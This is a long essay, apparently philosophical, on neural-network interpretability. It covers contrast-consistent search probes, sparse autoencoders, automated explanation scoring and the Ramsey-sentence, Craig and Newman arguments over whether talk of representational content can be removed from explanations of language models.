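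A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any way of classifying the questions, there is another probe that classifies every question in the chosen way and has the same loss. The new probe replaces *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ wherever the original probe disagrees with the chosen classification. This holds for a corrected loss that treats *p* and 1 − *p* symmetrically, which Farquhar and colleagues also used in their experiments.

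The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can compute them or that training would find them. They do show that the loss can't be the reason to expect CCS to find truth. If CCS does find truth, it must be because of which properties are easy to read from the activations, which depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure.

### What the search finds in practice

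Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS would find when they added distractions to the prompts. In one experiment, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the level of guessing. Many of the probes separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly, although others, which differed only in their random starting values, did not.

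In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out another explanation. The prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so a probe could succeed by detecting whether this opinion and Alice's used the same word. The experiment shows that the probes didn't track the review's sentiment, but not what they tracked instead.

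In a third experiment, the prompts never included Alice's opinion. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice labelled texts with the correct topic, except for texts about companies, which she always mislabelled because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer Alice would give. The correct topic was mostly predicted by two other label-free methods, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most.

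CCS and PCA otherwise agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. PCA doesn't use the relation between a statement and its negation, so this relation probably contributes little to the success of CCS. Both methods seem to find whatever difference between the paired activations is most prominent. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS implicitly assumes that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the researcher has subtracted the difference between "Yes" and "No".

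A defender could add further requirements, such as consistent probabilities for statements joined by "and". Farquhar and colleagues expect this to exclude "Banana" but not the beliefs of a character like Alice, which can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Burns has suggested that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing the beliefs of many groups and famous people helps a model predict text. Even with a short list, researchers would again need labelled statements to pick out the right feature.

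### Sparse autoencoders

CCS looks for one direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks each activation down into many. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, use the conventional design, a small network that turns an activation *h* into a list of numbers *z*, usually longer than *h*, and then turns *z* back into an approximation of *h*:

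*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*h*′ = *Dz* + *c*

Training determines the matrices *E* and *D* and the vectors *b* and *c*. Each number in *z* is called a latent, and its direction is the matching column of *D*. The approximation *h*′ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent, plus the constant vector *c*. Researchers often call latents "features", especially once they have interpreted them.

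Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the latents:

|*h* − *h*′|² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The penalty pushes most latents to zero on each input, and λ sets its strength. Another version has no penalty but keeps only the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Neither version uses labels or refers to a concept. Researchers hope that if only a few latents are active at a time, each will stand for one concept.

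The invented network with one number for plurality and one for spelling shows how this can go wrong. Its activations are (1, 1) for "cats", (1, −1) for "mice", (−1, −1) for "cat" and (−1, 1) for "bus". Suppose an SAE has four latents, each with a direction of length 1. If the directions lie along the two axes, every word activates one latent for plurality and one for spelling, each with a value of 1, so the latents add up to 2. If the directions lie along the diagonals, every word activates only one latent, with a value of 1.41. Both versions can reproduce the activations exactly, but the diagonal one has the lower penalty, so training favours it. That version has one latent for plurals like "cats" and another for plurals like "mice", but none for "plural", even if the later layers use only plurality.

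*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives a similar example. Suppose a model stores an object's colour and shape separately, and each has three possible values. Six latents would be enough, but a large SAE might learn nine, one for each combination. The latents a researcher finds therefore depend on the SAE's size and objective as well as on the network.

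### Naming a latent and scoring the name

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to interpret by hand. Researchers therefore show a language model passages in which a latent is active and ask it to explain what activates the latent. They score the explanation by testing whether a language model can use it to predict the latent's activity. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three such tests:

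- Simulation: the language model predicts the latent's value at each token, and the score measures how well the predictions correlate with the real values.
- Detection: the language model picks out the passages that contain tokens on which the latent is active.
- Fuzzing: the researcher marks tokens in each passage, and the language model judges whether they are tokens on which the latent is active.

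Replacing "plural" with an arbitrary symbol doesn't change the result of a probing experiment, because the labels are already fixed. The wording does matter when a language model uses an explanation to predict a latent's activations. If the explanation "plural nouns" became "property 7", the language model would have nothing to base its predictions on, and the score would probably fall to about chance. The score is evidence about the latent only because the language model can apply the concept.

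A researcher can still report the score without endorsing the explanation, by stating that this language model, given this string of words, makes judgements that match this latent with this AUROC. This is much like reporting that activations predict the tags that the Treebank's annotators assign, with the string in place of the concept and the language model in place of the annotators.

A high score, like a probe's accuracy, also leaves rival explanations open. The passages that activate a latent most strongly can mislead too. The DeepMind essay describes latents that, within one circuit, seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the passages that activated them most strongly across a whole dataset suggested something more specific.

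### Where the concept comes back

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz argues that methods like these can't avoid concepts altogether. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes what follows from applying it. Anyone who knows what "cat" means, for example, can infer that a cat is an animal. Räz examines several methods for finding concepts in image networks and argues that they all require people to specify or recognise a concept through a limited set of examples. These examples are only part of the extension, so they don't determine the meaning.

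One of these methods, network dissection, compares the image regions that activate a neuron with regions that a separate program has labelled "airplane", "grass" and so on. The program's labels come from a fixed list, so even the best match may be a poor one. People who inspect the regions themselves aren't limited to the list, but they may see a plane where the network detects a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

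Räz's argument also applies to CCS and SAEs, although researchers rely on concepts at different points in each. Researchers using CCS chose yes-or-no questions, paired each statement with its negation, and removed the difference they considered irrelevant. Someone who trains an SAE chooses the text, and a latent can't represent a distinction absent from that text. Researchers then select latents to study. Menon and colleagues, for instance, searched for latents that matched parts of speech. Naming and scoring the latents require a person or a language model that can already recognise the concept.

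A researcher can use a concept to decide which latent to study without making the concept part of a later result about that latent. Similarly, a chemist may choose a plant because of its use in folk medicine and then report only its chemical makeup. But if the researcher claims that the latent stands for the concept, the result has to include the concept.

Räz recommends combining methods with different weaknesses, such as testing a direction on chosen examples and generating an image that strongly activates a neuron. Agreement between the methods increases confidence in an interpretation. But if people identify an aeroplane in both the examples and the generated image, the two methods depend on the same people's ability to recognise aeroplanes.

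### Names that fit untrained networks

To test whether good explanations show that a network has learned something, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions that had random weights. As a control, they also gave the trained models a new random vector for every token, so two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

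For the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while scores for the control were close to chance. For small models, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained ones. In many cases, then, a language model could explain the latents of an untrained network about as well as those of a trained one.

Explanations of a random network's latents can be correct. The network tends to produce similar activations each time a word occurs, so an SAE can find a latent for "because", and an explanation that mentions "because" will score well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, the spread was generally lower, and the latents didn't become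 more complex in later layers.

The scores measure whether an explanation fits a latent, and a latent for a single word is easy to explain. They give little information about whether the network learned the concept in training. Comparing the network with a random one can help show whether it did, and requires no concept beyond those in the explanations. The result may not hold for every kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of networks trained on chess games in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

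### Readable latents that change nothing

A latent can also have a good explanation but no apparent effect on what the network does. Menon and colleagues studied this in small transformers trained on artificial languages, where a program can compute the relevant properties exactly. One language was arithmetic expressions written with the operator first, and another was a simple fragment of English. In each language, the transformers generated valid strings more than 99 percent of the time.

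In the arithmetic language, the researchers found a latent that was active exactly when the string needed one more expression to be complete. They fixed this latent at its largest observed magnitude, at the negative of that magnitude, and at zero while the model completed unfinished strings. If the latent controlled when the model stopped, these changes should have altered how many expressions it added. In the examples they report, the model still added the right number every time. Fixing a latent for adjectives at different values likewise had almost no visible effect on how often the English model produced adjectives.

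The experiment shows that this latent doesn't control the count by itself, although its activity matches the description almost perfectly. The arithmetic model may still have a counter. It could hardly produce valid strings without tracking how many expressions are missing, and other latents may carry the same information.

The choice of SAE also made a large difference. Menon and colleagues measured how often the English model still produced valid sentences when they replaced its activations with the SAE's approximations. For SAEs that kept only the *k* largest latents, the average was 92.46 percent without rescaling, but 0.37 percent when they rescaled both the inputs and the approximations. When they later added a term to the training objective to encourage causal effects, the resulting latents often did change the output as expected.

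*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports less extreme results from a language model. Ablating interpretable latents changed behaviour in the predicted direction, but the latents that responded most selectively to a variable weren't the ones with the largest effects. Together, the interpreted latents explained only about a third of the variance in the activations. The rest may contain noise, familiar concepts that the SAE missed, or structure that is hard to put into words.

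### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders are meant to put a whole activation into words. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes how they convert an activation into a description in ordinary language, then reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The quality of the reconstruction measures how much of the activation's information the description preserves.

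Computing this score requires neither labels nor a person to read the description. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the words have their usual meaning. Suppose the part that writes descriptions uses "The text is about boats" for plural subjects and "The text is about ships" for singular ones. If the part that reads them has learned the same code, it can recover the subject's number perfectly, but a person reading the description couldn't tell whether the subject was singular or plural.

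Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence of a similar problem. Lee, Cho and Kiela found that programs that could communicate in human language drifted away from it when further training rewarded them only for success on a shared task. Researchers could check for such codes by paraphrasing the description. If its ordinary meaning carries the information, replacing "boats" with "ships" should hardly affect the reconstruction.

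A poor reconstruction is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that no description captures the activation or that the autoencoder failed to find one that does. A longer description or a better autoencoder might recover more.

### Structures that no human concept fits

Pierucci and colleagues argue that models may use distinctions that people have no adequate concept for. They call the internal structures that carry such distinctions xeno-representations. Probes and many other methods start from a human concept, so researchers may keep finding familiar concepts mainly because those are the ones they look for.

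The argument depends on the difference between designating a structure and interpreting it. Suppose researchers can reliably locate a structure in a model and measure how active it is. They find that certain proofs, pieces of music and social situations activate it, that increasing its activity changes which words the model chooses, and that suppressing it removes these effects. They could know all of this before they had a good answer to what the structure represents.

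They propose three criteria for finding a xeno-representation:

1. Researchers can reproducibly identify the structure across a defined set of contexts.
2. Interventions show that it matters for the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give only a weak or unstable account of it, while the structure itself stays stable.

They recommend testing a candidate structure on data not used to find it, and comparing interventions on it with matched random interventions. Even the measured effect can be unfamiliar, as long as the researchers define it precisely. For example, it could be the probability that the first and fifteenth words of the output both contain the letter "a".

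The first two criteria are close to what a careful study of any direction would require, so a structure that meets them is a finding whether or not anyone can interpret it. The third is much weaker evidence, because researchers can fail to interpret a structure for several reasons. The DeepMind essay mentions a variable that counts how many times a procedure has repeated. This counter may correspond to nothing in the input or output, so a list of the passages that activate it would look meaningless. But programmers already have a concept for it, and could recognise it if they understood the procedure. A direction that mixes two familiar concepts could also be stable, have reproducible effects and be hard to name.

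Pierucci and colleagues describe hypothetical examples of xeno-representations, so their paper shows how someone might look for one but not that any exist. Other research makes their existence more plausible. Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and discusses evidence that image networks use predictive texture patterns that people don't use. Programs trained to cooperate can also develop effective codes that people find hard to interpret. But people might still be able to learn a distinction that they don't use or haven't yet worked out.

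### What the cardinality argument proves

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions. They define a property as any set of internal states, so a state has the property if it belongs to the set. A description is a finite string of symbols, and all such strings can be arranged in an endless list.

Suppose there are infinitely many states, and take an endless list of different ones. We can build a set that includes the nth state on the list exactly when the set described by the nth string doesn't contain it. (If the nth string describes no set, it doesn't matter whether the nth state goes in.) The new set differs from the set described by the nth string on the nth state, so no listed string describes it. Some properties therefore have no finite description in that language.

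Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. A network with *N* states has 2^*N* properties, and each has a finite description, since we can list the states that have it, but most of these lists would be too long to use. Even 1,000 states allow about 10³⁰¹ properties, whereas an alphabet of 100 characters allows only about 10²⁰⁰ descriptions of 100 characters. For real networks, the argument therefore shows that most properties have no short description.

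Neither version shows that a network uses any of the properties that lack a description. Nearly all of them are arbitrary collections of states, like names drawn at random from a telephone book. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the model does not use most such sets, and that which ones it does use is an empirical question.

The infinite version is even less relevant to structures that researchers find. Any structure found by a protocol has a finite description, namely the protocol, together with the network's weights if necessary. One example of a finite description in their paper is "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold t". Replacing "the refusal direction" with a list of its coordinates gives another finite description, and the same can be done for a direction that nobody can interpret. A xeno-representation that meets the first criterion therefore can't be one of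 the properties that the infinite argument shows to be indescribable.

A xeno-representation would have no description in terms of concepts that people understand. Counting strings can't show that a representation lacks such a description, because a page of coordinates and the word "plural" both count as finite strings. The proposal to look for xeno-representations doesn't depend on the cardinality argument and is easier to defend without it.

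### When a designation becomes a concept

Someone might object that researchers who can reliably identify a structure and tell each other about it already have a concept of what it represents. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Human concepts also change; nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago. On this view, a team that regularly uses "latent 4,117" to sort inputs and predict behaviour may have a new human concept with that name.

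Pierucci and colleagues could reply that the team can only read a measurement, since they have to run the network on each new input to find out whether the latent is active. But people also need instruments to detect radioactivity, and they still have a concept of it. They know what causes it, what it does to living tissue and how to block it. Räz's account of meaning suggests that this knowledge matters because someone who understands a concept can draw conclusions from applying it. A team that knows only the coordinates of latent 4,117 can conclude very little. As they learn what activates it and what follows, their designation gradually becomes a concept.

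The objection therefore refutes the claim that people could never form a concept for such a structure, at least if they can learn enough about it. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that no existing concept fits. Evidence can come before the concept even if only the weaker claim is true, because researchers can locate and test the structure while still working out what it represents.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023) suggests that people can sometimes learn what a network has found. Schut and colleagues extracted directions from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They selected directions that seemed new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions illustrating these directions, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four solved more positions afterwards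 than before.

The players learned from examples and didn't need a name for what they were learning. But four people are too few to estimate the usual size of the benefit, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The researchers had also chosen directions that were teachable, so the study can't show that people could learn every distinction AlphaZero uses. And a grandmaster who plays the right move may have learned a different rule that leads to the same move.

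In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for human concepts that people want to teach models and for model concepts that people need to learn. They argue that a useful new word should be general enough to apply in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of a model's answers and another made the answers more varied.

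These demonstrations show that a model can learn a new word for a concept people already have, such as length or variety, but they don't test whether people can learn a new word for a model's concept. Researchers could test this by teaching people a word using inputs that strongly activate a latent, then asking them to apply it to new inputs without seeing the latent's value. If their answers matched the latent on inputs chosen to rule out simpler explanations, they would have learned to draw the distinction, even if no existing word could express it.

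## Whether talk of content can be removed from the explanation

Suppose researchers have found a direction in a network, measured it on thousands of sentences and shown how changing it affects the output. Adding that the direction represents whether the subject is plural may seem pointless, because the network only multiplies and adds numbers. If it is pointless, researchers can remove content (what an internal state stands for) from the explanation.

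The argument for removing it has three premises:

- Determination: a network's weights and input determine its output.
- Redundancy: a claim about what the network represents adds no prediction to those that follow from the weights and the input.
- Economy: an explanation should leave out any claim that adds no prediction.

It follows that explanations should leave out claims about representation.

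### What follows from the weights

A model's weights and input determine its output, at least if the output is a probability for each possible next word, but this covers only outputs described as words and numbers. For example, the weights imply that the model prefers "greet" to "greets" after "the boys near the car". To conclude that the model chooses the right verb for plural subjects, someone must also specify which sentences have plural subjects. A researcher explaining why a model is good at agreement therefore needs the concept of a plural subject to say what the explanation is about.

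Talk of content is redundant for someone who already knows the network's output for every input, but nobody knows this about a language model. Geiger and colleagues list three reasons why people want more than an account of one fixed set of responses. People have seen only a small sample of the system's behaviour, they may want to predict what it will do after further training, and the task is usually open-ended and vaguely defined. Running the network shows its output for one input at a time, and doesn't show what it will do after further training. A claim about what the network represents lets a researcher predict many cases in advance, though the predictions may be wrong.

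Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022) that shows how such a claim can guide prediction. They gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from a limited part of the spectrum, and tested it on codes from another part. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34 percent of the time. The figure was 36 percent when they changed every pair in a way that preserved the distances and directions between colours, and 13 percent when they shuffled the pairs at random. A model that had only memorised the usual pairs should do badly on both altered versions, whereas one that represents how the colours are related should do badly only on the shuffled version, as this model did.

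Someone who rejects talk of content can reply that all three results followed from the weights, and that "the model responds to distances between colours" predicts them without the word "represents". The first point is true but unhelpful, since nobody could have read the results off the weights without running the model. The second is stronger, but anyone who makes it concedes that a list of calculations is not enough, since it replaces the claim about representation with another general claim.

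Economy is a doubtful reason to remove talk of content, because explanations have uses besides prediction. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. A physical account would describe different muscle movements for each route. If we attribute to the squirrel a goal and a representation of where things are, we can explain all the routes together. Yetman adds that unity is a limited standard for explanations, because "what happens, happens" covers every case but explains none. The claim that a network represents plurality is more informative, and it can be true of two networks that have no weights in common.

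### Which word a Ramsey sentence removes

A Ramsey sentence shows exactly what a theory says once a theoretical term is gone. Take the claim that the activations at a certain layer represent whether the subject is plural. Let *h*(*s*) be the activation on sentence *s*, and let R be the set of activations that represent the subject as plural. A simple version of the theory is:

1. For most sentences *s*, *h*(*s*) is in R if and only if the subject of *s* is plural.
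2. For any sentence, if a researcher replaces the activation with *a*, the model prefers "greet" to "greets" if and only if *a* is in R.

To form the Ramsey sentence, we replace R with a variable X and put "there is a set X of activations such that" at the front:

There is a set X of activations that meets two conditions. For most sentences *s*, the activation *h*(*s*) is in X if and only if the subject of *s* is plural. And for any sentence *s* and any activation *a*, if we replace *h*(*s*) with *a*, the model prefers "greet" to "greets" if and only if *a* is in X.

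The Ramsey sentence no longer contains the word "represent", but it still contains "plural". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) describes David Lewis's proposal that a term is theoretical with respect to a theory if that theory introduced it. Terms that people already understood count as observational for that theory, and the Ramsey sentence keeps them. "Plural" is one of these, since grammarians used it long before anyone trained a neural network. The procedure therefore removes the claim that a state has content but keeps the property that was supposed to be its content.

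The Ramsey sentence keeps all of the theory's testable consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that any theory and its Ramsey sentence imply exactly the same statements in the observational vocabulary. So any experiment described in terms of sentences, activations and verbs that would refute the theory about R would also refute its Ramsey sentence.

Reasoning with Ramsey sentences is harder, though. Suppose one team reports that there is a set of activations that follows the subject's number and controls the verb. Another team reports that there is a set that follows the subject's number and controls whether the next sentence begins with "They" or "It". We can't conclude that one set does both. With the original term, each team would have made a claim about R, and we could have combined them. Without it, we have to state both findings in a single sentence with only one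 "there is". Frank Ramsey said that the separate statements of a theory, like the sentences in a story that begins "Once upon a time", don't have complete meanings on their own.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed restoring the term by adding a conditional, now called the Carnap sentence: if the Ramsey sentence is true, then so is the original theory. In this case, if some set of activations follows the subject's number and controls the verb in the way described, then that set is R. Carnap regarded the conditional as a matter of meaning that makes no claim about the world. On that view, "represents" is a convenient label, and researchers would lose little by dropping it.

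The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on the usual account of truth, a Ramsey sentence can be true when the original theory is false, because something other than what the theory's term refers to may fit the description. This matters for "represents" if the word means more than following one thing and controlling another, as it seems to. According to our theory, R follows the subject's number for most sentences. Anyone who talks of representation will call the exceptions mistakes, but we learn from the Ramsey sentence only that there are exceptions.

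### The theoretician's dilemma

The argument for removing content resembles an older one about science in general, which Hempel (1958) examined in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*. Its premise is that a theory's purpose is to connect observations with other observations. Theoretical terms that fail to do this are unnecessary, and so are terms that succeed, because a law could then connect the observations directly. This argument matched the views of behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who argued that if a stimulus determines an inner state and that state determines a response, the psychologist can study the response as a function of the stimulus and skip the state between them.

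Skinner objected to using inner states in explanations partly because psychologists usually can't observe or control them. Interpretability researchers can do both with an activation, so they have a good reason to include it in the explanation. That doesn't settle whether they should also say what the activation stands for.

Removing a term is easy when it has a definition. Hempel's example begins with the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks. This rule has exceptions, such as hollow iron spheres and some heavy woods. Under a better law, a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. Specific gravity is defined as weight divided by volume, so we can replace the term in the law with that quotient.

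Mental terms are harder to define. Hempel quotes the psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues, who defined what it means for a rat to expect food at a place L. Their definition says that if the rat is hungry, has learned to run along a certain path, and finds that path blocked, it will take whichever other path points directly to L. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the definition implies that every untested rat expects food at L. Carnap's remedy was to define the term only for rats under test.

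The same problem arises if we define "this activation represents the subject as plural" as "if a researcher copies this activation into another sentence, the model switches to a plural verb". On the standard logical reading of "if", every activation that nobody has copied would count as representing a plural subject. Carnap's remedy would leave the term undefined for nearly all activations. A better option for a network is to ask what would happen if someone copied the activation. The weights determine the answer, and a researcher can run the experiment on any activation without changing the others. This makes the definition usable, though it still mentions plural verbs but not the subject.

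### Craig's theorem

Even without definitions, there is a general way to remove theoretical terms. The logician William Craig proved in 1953 that it works for any theory in first-order logic whose theorems a computer could list one after another. Suppose we divide the theory's vocabulary into theoretical and observational terms. Then there is a second theory that uses only the observational terms, has exactly the same observational theorems, and has axioms that a computer can recognise. The construction has two steps:

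1. Let a program derive the theorems of the original theory and keep the ones without theoretical terms. Call them A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on.
2. Keep A₁ as the first axiom, make "A₂ and A₂" the second, "A₃ and A₃ and A₃" the third, and continue in the same way.

The repetition lets a program check whether a sentence is an axiom. With the plain list from step 1, a sentence that hasn't appeared yet might still appear later, so the program could run forever. With the repetitions, the *n*th axiom has at least *n* symbols, so to check a sentence of 50 symbols, the program only has to produce the first 50 axioms. The repetition doesn't change what the axioms imply, since "A and A" is equivalent to A.

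If "represents" is the theoretical term, the new theory about a language model is an endless list of statements about subjects, activations and verbs. The list still contains the word "plural", because that word is in the vocabulary we chose to keep. The list is also of little use to researchers, who would first have to derive each entry from the original theory and couldn't tell from the list why its entries belong together. Hempel accepted that Craig's theorem makes theoretical terms removable in principle, but objected that the resulting axioms are unmanageable in practice.

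His other objection was that the theorem preserves only what a theory implies with certainty, whereas scientists also make inductive inferences, in which the evidence makes a conclusion probable. Suppose a hypothesis about a model states that whenever it represents a subject as plural, three things happen:

- A certain probe gives a high reading.
- The model prefers "greet" to "greets".
- The model prefers "They" to "It" at the start of the next sentence.

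This hypothesis implies nothing about the three signs by themselves. A sentence could show the first two but not the third, as long as the model didn't represent the subject as plural. Craig's procedure would therefore return only truths of logic. The Ramsey sentence, "there is a set of sentences on which all three signs appear", is also trivially true, because the empty set satisfies it.

Yet the hypothesis can support a prediction. Suppose the model represents the subject as plural on half the sentences, and that on the other half each sign appears by chance 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The third sign then has a 55 percent chance of appearing on a randomly chosen sentence. If the first two signs have appeared, the chance rises to 99 percent, because they make it very likely that the model represents the subject as plural.

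Philosophers have disputed whether this shows that scientists need theoretical terms. An opponent can simply state that 99 percent of the sentences that show the first two signs also show the third. But before anyone has measured the third sign, the only reason to believe this figure is the assumption that a single state produces all three. The opponent can add that assumption by asserting that there is a state that produces the signs with these probabilities, which would preserve the prediction without saying that the state represents anything.

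Hempel's inductive reply is therefore a good defence of hidden states but a weaker defence of content. A similar limit applies to a reply by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who objected in 1965 that prediction is not the only aim of science. Scientists use terms like "virus" because they want to talk about viruses. The same reasoning allows interpretability researchers to talk about activations, which their opponents never asked them to give up.

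### Newman's objection and unrestricted maps

The opponent might go further and replace "plural" with a variable too. The mathematician Max Newman objected to this kind of move in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's argument that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can have any structure. For example, suppose Ann is the mother of Ben and Cara, and Cara is the mother of Dan. Four books have the same structure if some relation holds from book 1 to books 2 and 3, and from book 3 to book 4. We can define a relation as exactly those three pairs, so the claim that some such relation exists tells us only that there are at least four books.

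William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman applied the objection to Ramsey sentences in 1985. *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* summarises them as arguing that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true roughly if and only if the theory fits the observable facts, perhaps with a condition on how many things there are.

In the Ramsey sentence about the verb, only one set X can satisfy the second clause, namely the set of activations that make the model prefer "greet". The sentence therefore amounts to two findings: this activation alone settles the choice of verb, and the choice usually matches the subject's number. At the final layer, the activation at the last position always settles the choice, so there the sentence means only that the model is usually right. To say more about how the model works, a researcher would have to add conditions, for example that the layer is early, that a linear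 boundary separates X from other activations, or that X also controls pronouns.

We can remove the word "plural" by replacing "the subject of *s* is plural" with "*s* has property Y" and putting "there is a property Y" at the front. But Y could then be the property of being a sentence after which the model prefers "greet". That makes the first clause true of every sentence, even if the model chooses its verbs by counting letters. The only finding left is that this activation determines the model's choice of verb. Without "plural", the statement is no longer about grammar, and its claim about the input is nearly empty.

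With no restrictions on the alignment map, a sufficiently large network can be matched to any algorithm that solves its task. Geiger and colleagues compare this result with arguments by Putnam and by John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects implement every computation. They describe the new result as even stronger, because it concerns causal models with separate parts, and philosophers had hoped that requiring such parts would block the earlier arguments. They don't mention Newman here, but the result closely parallels his objection. The network has to solve the task, much as a theory has to fit the observable facts, and it has to be large enough, much as Newman's collection needs enough members. Given these two conditions and some technical ones, such as that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, a suitable map must exist, just as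 a suitable relation must exist among the books.

A relation defined as a set of pairs of books doesn't let anyone do anything to the books, but a researcher can use an alignment map to change the network's activations so that its output changes as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues think the minimal notion of implementation is worth having because it gives this control. A map can therefore show how to manipulate a network without showing what the network represents.

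The obvious remedy in both cases is to restrict which relations or maps count. Newman's objection fails if the relation has to be "is the mother of", and the result about maps no longer applies if the maps have to be linear. Researchers can limit the maps without naming a concept, but this restricts only the link between activations and variables. To restrict the link between variables and inputs, they would have to limit Y to a class of natural or simple properties of sentences, and plurality might not be the simplest property in that class that fits the data.

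### Content as a gloss and content as an explanation

Philosophers who study the brain also disagree about whether content explains anything. Frances Egan argues that a computational theory consists of a mathematical function, a mechanism that computes it, and facts about the environment that make computing it useful. For example, in David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage applies a mathematical filter to the pattern of light on the retina. In our surroundings, sharp changes in light often occur at the edges of objects, so computing this function helps an animal see objects. Scientists say that this stage represents edges, which Egan calls a gloss. The gloss connects the mathematics to the ability they wanted to explain, but the theory doesn't need it. In surroundings where light behaved differently, the same mechanism would compute the same function, but scientists might say it represents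 something else.

Egan does keep one kind of content, since she takes the mechanism's states to stand for the function's numerical inputs and outputs. For her, the gloss is content about the world, such as edges or, in a language model, plural subjects.

Shea gives content a larger role. As Harding summarises his account, a component represents a property if it carries information that helps explain how the system performs a task function, which is a robust outcome that natural selection or learning has stabilised. Yetman quotes Shea's claim that "correct and incorrect representation explains successful and unsuccessful behavior". On this account, a trained network would have a direction for plurality because tracking plurality reduced its errors in training, and the accuracy of that direction would explain why the network now produces the right verb forms.

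An account in Egan's style can explain the same success without the word "represents". The layer computes a number, and the later layers produce a plural verb if the number is high. In English text the number is usually high when the subject is plural, so the verb is usually right. But this explanation depends on a fact about English that we state using the word "plural". Without that fact, we could still explain why the model outputs "greet", but not why "greet" is the right word.

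The difference between Shea's and Egan's views is clearer when the network's surroundings change. Suppose a company trains a network on sincere film reviews and then uses it on a website where most of the praise is ironic. A direction that was high for favourable reviews is now high for insults such as "a triumph, if you enjoy watching paint dry". On Shea's view, training gave the direction its content, so the network now misrepresents these reviews as favourable. On Egan's view, we can describe the direction as tracking either favourable opinion or words of praise, depending on what we want to explain. Both views are compatible with the same activations and outputs, but they differ on whether the label "favourable" is wrong because of a fact about the network or only because of how we want to use the label.

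Shea's description is more useful for repairing the network, because it identifies an error and gives the correct value. Egan's is better when two contents fit the training data equally well. If every favourable review in training also used words of praise, training gives no reason to prefer one content to the other, and a theory that requires a single answer may assume a fact that doesn't exist.

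Harding leaves room for a more radical position than Egan's, an error theory, which holds that all talk of language models representing properties is misleading. Explanations would describe either the model's arithmetic or the overall relation between its inputs and outputs, and there would be no level in between at which the model handles information about grammar. Harding finds it more plausible that models do represent linguistic properties, and adds that nobody can argue for the error theory without first saying what representation would be.

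### Correcting an error

Harding's Misrepresentation criterion, that an activation must in principle be able to misrepresent Z, gives content a role that correlation alone doesn't fill. An activation misrepresents Z only if the activations generally carry information about Z and the later layers process this one as if the input had a different label from its true one.

To test for this, Harding describes a "correct" intervention, where "correct" is a verb. The researcher changes the activation so that probes for Z move closer to the true label. Let *p* be the true distribution over labels, *g*(*h*) a probe's prediction from the activation, and *a*(*h*) the activation after the change. The intervention must satisfy:

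KL(*p* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) < KL(*p* ‖ *g*(*h*)) for every successful and plausible probe *g*

The intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged, which is the control condition for ablations. The activation misrepresents Z if and only if this intervention improves the output.

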